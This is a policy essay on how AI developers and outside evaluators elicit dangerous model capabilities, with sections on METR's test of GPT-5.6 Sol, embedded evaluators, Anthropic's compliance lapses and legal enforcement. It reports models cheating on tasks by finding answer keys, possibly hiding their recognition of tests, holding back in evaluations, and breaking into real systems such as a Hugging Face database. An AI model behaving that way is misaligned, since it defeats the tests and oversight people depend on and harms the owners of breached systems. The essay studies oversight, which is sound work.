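None of the three methods is right in every case. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer key instead of doing the work. Leaving it out assumes that the missing attempts would have gone like the others, but a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

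METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The uncertainty is large enough to reverse a threshold decision. If a framework's threshold were 40 hours, a developer could triple the lowest estimate to allow for further elicitation and still conclude that Sol fell short. The other two estimates would exceed the threshold even without that allowance.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and the benchmark scores OpenAI shared. These are reasonable grounds, and the Critical threshold is a high bar. But where METR's own measurement failed, it relied partly on the developer's figures, which an outside test is supposed to check.

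Better access helped METR discover that the measurement was unreliable. Raw reasoning can reveal cheating that a final answer conceals, and an evaluator without it might have confidently published a badly wrong figure. But METR also needed long tasks without exploitable faults and the time to write them, which access could not provide. METR suspected that its scaffold's prompts and the wording of its tasks also affected how often models cheated. Testers could check this through ordinary elicitation work, by changing the wording and repeating the runs. METR reported no such repeat for Sol.

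METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI detected and reported it, so METR thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR added that fewer visible problems in a later model might be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that Sol said it recognised a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer, OpenAI cautioned in the system card that a model might recognise a test without saying so. Access to the raw chain of thought would not reveal this if the model did not write it there.

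In July, Sol and another OpenAI model broke into a database at Hugging Face, which showed the limits of METR's reassurance. Open misbehaviour is easier to notice, but it can still do harm before anyone stops it.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post because METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR said both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR called the arrangement "an excellent step forward" but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

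The informal understanding seems to have held in this case, but METR's conclusion suited OpenAI. The case therefore doesn't show whether such an understanding would hold if an evaluator reached an unfavorable conclusion.

### Confidentiality, security and capacity

Developers have good reasons to limit what they share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work would be useful to malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who work with several developers could also carry secrets from one to another, even by accident. Sharing a helpful-only version adds a security risk, because it will answer requests that a released model declines and each outside account with access gives thieves another target.

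Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to protect their held-out test sets, which contain questions the model has not seen. An evaluator who runs such a test through a developer's service sends the developer every question. If the developer later trained on those questions, the next model could score higher without being more capable. In a threshold test, a dishonest developer could instead train the model to fail them. Bucknall and colleagues therefore want arrangements that protect both sides.

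Some of these problems have practical solutions. A developer can keep the weights and run an evaluator's fine-tuning itself, or have evaluators work on its premises, as OpenAI does in its recent pilots. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could examine sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion. This would keep the internals confidential and make the developer's claim somewhat more credible, but readers would have to trust the evaluator, as they did with the GPT-5 checklist.

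Evaluators are also short of people. METR staff have acknowledged that the organisation could not commit to thorough tests of every leading developer's models at short notice. But they saw developers' reluctance to share access and information as a bigger obstacle, and suggested that evaluators could help with less labour by reviewing test plans or having an observer inside a company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. The twelve that involved the developer were all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but the list includes none of their models.

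Short notice makes the shortage worse. A small organisation could plan for a release months away, but evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, who spoke to NPR. SecureBio agreed to five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release and narrowed the scope of its assessment, but then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate terms.

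### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match him. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, speak directly to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. For elicitation, this would mean seeing the failed runs and the set-ups that testers discarded, which system cards mostly leave out.

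Apollo Research has argued that tests just before release miss some risks. It also argues that developers know more about their own training runs than an outsider can learn, but may lack expertise in scheming, its term for a model covertly pursuing its own aims. Apollo says a specialist could build up that expertise and use it at several companies, but acknowledges that this works only if such assessments become normal practice.

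According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main weakness is that bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, while AI evaluators are there at the developer's invitation.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises another objection in its title, and discusses how to make the results of the promised access useful. The test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports that objection, because METR had access to two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, and OpenAI's guidance, but still had no reliable number. Embedded evaluators will produce stronger evidence only if they also have good tasks, enough time, and permission to report what they found. But the Frontier Risk Report shows that some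 evidence is impossible to get without deep access.

### What the companies have put in place

Anthropic began working with Accenture, a consulting firm, in September. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table lists the arrangements and one main limit on each.

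| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | Less access and freedom to publish than METR |
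| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls | Six staff for four months, on agreed claims and models |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

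METR has the strongest terms. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is a clear improvement on the GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement, in which OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. Anthropic withholds model architecture because METR also works with other companies, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. This could become a serious gap, because METR's argument about hidden reasoning in May relied heavily on architecture.

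Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although it reviews the subject in which Anthropic still had to rule out a threshold for Claude Opus 5.5. If SecureBio found that weak elicitation had made a model look less dangerous, it would need Anthropic's approval to publish that finding. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publishing rights after the review.

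OpenAI's terms are narrower. It calls the first phase of its embedded assessments a pilot, and the initial work covers alignment and safeguards rather than dangerous abilities. None of the four assessments is designed to find out whether OpenAI elicited a model well enough before placing it below a threshold. METR can run elicitation experiments on the training run it studies, but their purpose is to look for misbehaviour. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's tests, but only those for behaviours such as deception and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A similar review of OpenAI's biology and hacking tests would come closer to checking whether its elicitation was good enough.

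Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's team can study code, training data and reasoning from reinforcement learning, and can question intermediate checkpoints. It can suggest staff to speak to, but OpenAI must authorise them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

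The agreement also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo must either establish a finding independently or get OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls the right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. It matters for elicitation because a reader who knows what evaluators could not check can choose a larger g.

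In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to Slack, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilots as a first phase, and it has agreed with Transluce to aim for a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

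### Independence

Evaluators depend on developers even when they take no fee. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff, and some people involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field that has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to one estimate reported by NPR.

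Accenture has a larger conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. They also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove the fee, but the nonprofits would still need access.

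Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Outsiders can't settle why the company fired them, but staff with that fear are less likely to tell an embedded evaluator that a test was rushed or that a better scaffold was available.

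## Lapses developers have reported, and who can enforce the promises

Outside evaluators see only what developers show them, and staff who speak to outsiders may risk their jobs, so some of the best evidence of broken testing promises comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic gave the fullest account in 2024. At that time, outsiders could do little about the lapses except complain. California and the European Union have since given public authorities some power to act.

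### Anthropic's admission of October 2024

Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy together with its first review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It summarised the review in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and gave a longer account on its page of policy updates, where Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

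- It finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It tested autonomy with different tasks from the placeholders in the policy, without updating the policy.
- It ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting.
- In one area of risk, which it did not name, it had not designed its tests to show the 6x buffer in effective compute.

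Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It had used the three extra days to refine its elicitation, and it considered the new autonomy tasks a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It said its models were still far enough from the thresholds, and all of them remained at ASL-2.

The second item depends on how one reads an ambiguous policy. Version 1.0 set the autonomy threshold at 50% success on five tasks in an appendix, which described them as placeholders that would almost certainly change. Anthropic could reasonably take this as permission to write better ones. But replacing the tasks can move the threshold, so outsiders need to know when that happens.

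### How large the shortfall was

Anthropic described the missing techniques inconsistently. In the announcement, it said that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance". On the updates page, it called the same techniques basic and wrote that "we believe the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, did not believe this and thought it conflicted with the company's earlier statements about its testing. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy replied that the under-elicitation had been significant. The employee said the risk was low because the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over.

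Anthropic stated publicly that g, the allowance for further elicitation, was small, whereas the employee said that g was large but M + g was still below T. The employee's claim is easier to believe, because an earlier Anthropic report had counted an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts. Testers had therefore used repeated attempts in at least one set of tests, and presumably knew how much these could improve results.

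The employee's defence needs a reliable estimate of the distance to the threshold, so the fourth lapse matters here. In the area without a designed buffer, Anthropic's techniques could not give confident predictions, so it relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It did not say whether the tests with missing techniques were in the same area. If they were, Anthropic was excusing the missing techniques with a margin it had not reliably measured. Anthropic said that its internal Capability Report recorded the missing techniques, but outsiders could not read it.

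### Changing the rules in the same release

Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of its compliance. The table shows what happened to the rule behind each lapse, at the time and in the July 2026 version.

| Lapse | Change in October 2024 | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests three days late | Interval lengthened from three months to six | No testing interval |
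| Different autonomy tasks | Ambiguity about the tasks removed | No named tasks |
| Missing elicitation techniques | Systematic tracking of gaps; testers to match realistic attackers | No elicitation standard |
| Buffer not shown in one area | 6x buffer dropped | No buffer |

There is a good case for the change to the interval. Version 1.0 implied that each round had to finish within three months of the last, so testers faced a deadline without knowing how long the new tests would take. Rushing the elicitation to save three days would have satisfied the rule but made the results worse. Anthropic also chose to disclose the delay, which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

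One objection is that a company that can rewrite a rule after breaking it is under little pressure to keep it. Repeating the first, second and fourth lapses a month later would have broken no rule. The new interval was also harder to check. Anthropic promised to begin full testing if six months had passed and to make a preliminary assessment "routinely", but it did not say how often that was.

Neither argument really applies to the missing techniques. Testers did not need a looser policy to ask a model to reason step by step. Tracking the gaps was the right remedy, and the natural next step would be to publish a list of the techniques each test had lacked, with new scores once testers had added them. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published such a list.

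### Later disclosures by Anthropic

A year later, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* whether the company's models might take harmful actions of their own accord. They concluded that the risk from models in use in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic staff reviewed the report, and so did METR.

In an appendix, Anthropic (2025) made a more precise admission than the one of 2024. For one test of covert sabotage, most of the elicitation work dated from before models commonly showed users their extended reasoning. Staff had improved the prompts by trying changes and reading transcripts, without systematic experiments. For another test, they did no elicitation specific to each model. Claude Opus 4 did worse on part of that test than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic acknowledged cast some doubt on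 the results. Because each caveat applies to a specific test, readers can discount that test's score, which the 2024 phrase "some of our evaluations" did not allow.

The report also relied on the claim that the model's apparent abilities were not dramatically lower than its scale, training method and earlier results in training would suggest. A large unexplained shortfall could mean that the model was holding back or that the testers had missed something. Anthropic said it did not have highly precise forecasts, so this comparison would catch a large shortfall but probably not a moderate one.

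Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in 2026, and METR objected to the reasoning in the first report's section on automated research as well as its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic was preparing a revised text, but METR published its original review beside the updated one and recommended the original because it covered the report as METR had first received it. If METR had not published both, readers might have seen only a review of the improved argument.

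Anthropic's second Risk Report, of August 14, disclosed a lapse that the company had not known about when it wrote the first. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had to lower the verdict it had given itself in February, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a quiet retroactive downgrade.

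This was a failure of safeguards, not of elicitation, but it shows a limit of self-reporting that applies to both, because a company can disclose only what it has noticed. A company that took eleven months to notice missing filters could also overlook a poor scaffold, whose only sign is a low score. The August report still rated the risk from automated research "low", but according to rud.is it did so with noticeably less conviction, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. Once models score near the top of a test, better elicitation on that test cannot show whether they are below the threshold.

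Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also treats the two kinds of lapse differently. In it, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards that a Risk Report describes, or to report noteworthy deviations. This promise covers missing filters, but no similar promise covers deviations in testing, so Anthropic could omit a basic technique from a test without having to report it as a departure from the policy.

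### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published a review of its own compliance like Anthropic's. OpenAI has warned generally that elicitation gives only a lower bound on capability, and its protein-binding test was flawed because it contained a clue, but OpenAI did not describe either as a failure to keep a promise.

The case closest to a broken promise is OpenAI's omission of task fine-tuning in 2025. OpenAI said that no standard required the step, but its own 2023 framework did. Anthropic might have used a similar defense in 2024, since its policy did not name best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting. Google DeepMind's framework mentions elicitation so briefly that it would be hard to show that the company had broken it.

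Comparing developers by their reported lapses is misleading, because some developers that have had lapses don't look for them or don't publish them. Suppose that eight of ten developers have had a serious testing lapse, and that half of those eight look for it and publish what they find. Of the six developers with no public lapse, four have had one and two have a clean record. A silent developer therefore has a one in three chance of a clean record, compared with one in five for a developer chosen at random, but it has still probably had a lapse.

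Disclosing a lapse can also bring scrutiny that a developer would otherwise avoid. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, demanded information in August, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models, dates and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether it could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. The office could ask these reasonable questions only because Anthropic had reviewed its runs and published figures from the review.

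Readers who follow the subject closely may give developers more credit for candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that he had at first been sceptical of the reports but was now grateful for them, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it "did not have to disclose". His view of the company became moderately more favourable, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst. The law did not require Anthropic to disclose the missing filters, but the company's own policy called for it.

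### Reviews of compliance

Anthropic has promised to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. This check would not depend on the company reporting its own lapses. Version 2.0 of the policy included the same promise, so the first review was due around the end of 2025. It is unclear whether one has taken place. Anthropic did not promise to publish the reviews, so the absence of a public report does not show that it broke its promise.

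Even a published review might reveal little about elicitation, because Anthropic limits the review to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether a Risk Report appeared within six months of the last one, or whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. Under version 2.2, the reviewer could also have checked whether testers had done the basic fine-tuning that the policy required. Version 3.4 has no such requirement. It does promise significant effort in investigating risks, but whether an effort was significant is a question of substance, which the review excludes.

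The external reviews of Risk Reports can go further, since they cover substance. Reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. They have to protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review that the rules would not otherwise require, though it can ask for that review to be private. However, reviewers judge whether the company's case is convincing, not whether it kept a promise.

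Staff are the other likely source. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously, and they can choose to report to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The company must investigate. If it substantiates a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell its board, and it "may" then inform the public. In February 2026, it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something counts as a breach, which could help a tester who doubts a test but does not want to accuse a colleague. These channels apply to elicitation only if the policy contains an elicitation rule that someone can break.

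### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they are implementing the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

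SB 53 binds developers to their own descriptions of how they will elicit dangerous abilities, but it sets no minimum level of effort. Suppose one company writes that it will fine-tune every model on biology tasks before testing, and another writes that it will use appropriate elicitation methods. If both skip the fine-tuning, the second faces much less legal risk for the same testing. The attorney general can prove from the test records that the first company broke its framework. To win against the second, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that appropriate methods had to include fine-tuning.

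The penalty is also small compared with the cost of elicitation. The 1% in Anthropic's 2023 policy would come to $10 million for a $1 billion model. A company that considered only the fine would save money by skipping the elicitation, but the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry it more, and fines for several violations would add up.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach, with published frameworks, incident reports and fines. Both laws draw heavily on the companies' voluntary policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for them and for the EU's AI Act. The next law is therefore less likely to include an elicitation promise that the companies have already dropped.

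### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has gone further by setting its own standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

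Signatories of the Code commit to reducing the risk of under-elicitation and of models deceiving their testers. The methods the Code mentions include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and changes to the compute a model uses during a test. At a minimum, testers must match both what realistic misusers could get out of the model and the tools and scaffolds that people are likely to use with it. This resembles the attacker standard in Anthropic's version 2.2 and OpenAI's current framework, but also covers ordinary use, which Google DeepMind's framework emphasises. Anthropic therefore still had a commitment on elicitation after it removed the one in its own policy in February 2026, although the policy does not mention this.

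The Code also calls for testers to have enough compute for long runs and repeats, enough staff and engineering support, and adequate time, with at least 20 business days as its example for most evaluations. The example is not a strict minimum, so a company that gave its testers 15 days could argue that this was enough for a particular model, but it would have to make that argument to the Commission.

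Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, more than it would save by doing less elicitation. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers over the quality of a developer's tests.

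The Commission's power to run tests is particularly well suited to checking elicitation. If a developer placed a model below a threshold, Commission experts might raise its score past that threshold in a few days with a public scaffold. That would be the second team's result that METR recommends, and the developer could not have refused the test. But the experts would need the same scarce skills as existing evaluators. Outsiders will also find this process hard to follow, because signatories send their detailed model reports to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish at most a summary.

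### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

Anthropic (2026) keeps its legal commitments in its compliance framework and its voluntary view of best practice in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its reason is to keep the policy short and focused on the most severe risks. The separation also makes falling short of the policy, the more ambitious document, less likely to breach the law.

Anthropic's voluntary policy is not always more ambitious than its compliance framework. The thresholds in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic assesses hacking, harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear weapons only in the compliance framework. Scaffolds and token budgets have changed scores most for hacking, so the document with legal force is the one that matters there. The voluntary policy also no longer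 has an elicitation standard, so there is little evidence here that freedom from liability has led Anthropic to promise more.

Judging by the dates, the law probably did not cause most of the vagueness. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened their wording between October 2024 and April 2025, but California's governor signed SB 53 only in September 2025. The EU's AI Act was already law, but its duties for general-purpose models did not start until August 2025. The companies gave other reasons for the changes, several of them good. Only Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 came after SB 53 took effect, and the company attributed it to ambiguous thresholds, slow governments and competition.

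Still, a law like California's gives developers a reason not to restore specific promises, since each one would create a new way to break the law. This incentive is weaker in the EU, where the duty to elicit well comes from the Act and the Code, so a developer gains less by writing vaguely. Several parts of the Code are open to argument, including what counts as a realistic misuser, but the Commission would have a say in the answer. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer largely chooses the words against which a court will judge it.

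Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 of its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding who must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In the meantime, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this voluntarily. Any of these groups would have to decide how much elicitation is enough, which Anthropic's policy no longer specifies.

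## When weak elicitation changes a threshold decision

The amount of elicitation needed depends on how close a model is to the threshold. A shortfall changes a decision only if the ability that testers missed would have put the model over the threshold and the developer used the low score to go without safeguards. Developers can therefore defend a weak test by arguing that the model was too far below the threshold for the weakness to matter, or by applying the safeguards without settling whether the model crosses it.

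### The argument from distance

Testers can rule a model out if M + g < T, where M is the model's score, g is what better elicitation could add, and T is the threshold. A poor set-up then does no harm, because the model would have stayed below the threshold even with an excellent one. An Anthropic employee made this argument in 2024 to defend the absence of some techniques from the company's tests.

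In the scaffold comparisons described earlier, the largest gain was 34 points. If the threshold is 50, a model that scores 5 would reach only 39 with a gain of that size, so its testers could use a bad scaffold and still make the right decision.

The argument requires an upper bound on g. A measured gain doesn't provide one, because it is only the difference between two set-ups that someone tried, and gains from different sources can add up. If a larger token budget gave the same model another 12 points, it would reach 51. A rough estimate of g is good enough when the distance is very large, as it was for Astra on OpenAI's DNA-design test, but not when a modest improvement could close it, as on the virus-assembly test.

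The score must also rise steadily as a model gets closer to the dangerous ability. All-or-nothing tests measure this progress badly. Suppose a model completes each step of a ten-step attack 70% of the time. If the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. If better elicitation raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model finishes the attack about 35% of the time. A tester who saw only the 3% would think the model was much further from the threshold than it was.

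OpenAI relied on a result of this kind in July 2026, when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical level in cybersecurity partly because the model could not complete an attack on a hardened target. The result did not show how close Sol came to completing one.

The argument gets weaker as models improve, because the distance shrinks with each generation, while the tests of token budgets and scaffolds suggest that g may not. Sometimes testers cannot measure the distance at all, as METR found with Sol's time horizon.

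Anthropic's 2025 policy had two provisions for this problem. For the two thresholds on automated research, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails this easier test is presumably well short of automating a researcher's job, so the elicitation can be less thorough. Once a model passes, the developer has to test for the threshold itself. The policy also let the Responsible Scaling Officer allow less than the usual fourfold growth in effective compute when a model was barely below a threshold.

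### Distance from another model

A developer can also argue that a model is below a threshold by comparing it with another model. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The reasoning is that if Mythos 5 is below the threshold, a weaker model must be too. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that testers elicited both models equally well. A scaffold that suits the larger model may hold back the smaller one, as Starace found when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to plan before acting. And if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the argument for Sonnet 5 fails too.

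Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 was not enough of an advance on Claude Opus 4 for the company's policy to require new threshold tests, although Anthropic ran some automated ones voluntarily. The policy compared each model with the last fully tested one, so a series of small improvements would still eventually trigger testing. But Anthropic measured the increase in effective compute with automated tests, and poorly set-up tests could make a new model look closer to the old one than it was.

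Relying on comparisons with a stronger model also gives testers less practice. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had skipped much of its manual testing of that model because Mythos was better. He accepted that the evidence was sufficient in this case, but thought the company should keep doing manual tests. Testers learn how to elicit a model's capabilities partly by working with it, so the skipped sessions might have helped them test the next model that came close to a threshold.

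### Precautionary classification

A developer that cannot show that M + g is below T can treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the safeguards anyway. The size of g then no longer matters for that threshold. This is often sensible, especially when the developer has already built the safeguards and a good elicitation study would take weeks. The main downside is for users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

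The table lists four cases in which a developer applied stricter measures without having shown that a model had crossed the threshold. It also shows how OpenAI later resolved the doubt about Astra.

| Model and date | Threshold | What the developer concluded from its tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training make weapons | Could not rule out significant help | ASL-3 safeguards |
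| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity | No definitive evidence, but could not rule it out | Treated as High |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Preliminary results too strong to rule it out | Tighter controls; some internal work paused |
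| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same | New exploits for well-defended software | Designated Critical |

According to a summary of the system card, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Opus 4 could help people acquire a biological weapon, had experts probe the model, and tested it on virology problems and on evading DNA suppliers' screening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from most thieves.

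OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The decision was easier because the company had been preparing. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI outlined safeguards in June 2025 for models approaching High in biology. It still described its High rating in biology as a precaution when it released Astra fourteen months later. A developer that already has safeguards in place has little reason to find out whether a model needs them.

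GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High therefore did some good even if the model was below the threshold, because the company had protections to build on when more capable models arrived.

On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, 54 days after publishing its conclusion that GPT-5.6 was below that level.

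More testing gave OpenAI positive evidence of Astra's capabilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. This evidence did not depend on g, because better elicitation could only have made Astra look more capable.

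Precaution protects people only if the safeguards work, and no one noticed for eleven months that Anthropic's biology filters were missing. Developers also apply precaution selectively. OpenAI did not apply it to AI self-improvement, where the company placed Astra below High based on its tests.

Anthropic took a partial precaution for its research threshold. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to the standard that applied above the threshold, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". It nevertheless announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. The other main requirement under the policy at the time was ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced with Opus 4, so the precaution required little beyond the report.

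### The next threshold

If, as a precaution, a developer treats a model as having crossed threshold T1, it no longer has to show that M + g < T1, but it still has to show that M + g is below the next threshold, T2. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to do this follow-up assessment while it upgraded its safeguards. For Opus 4, the assessment included experts probing the model for the more dangerous abilities associated with ASL-4.

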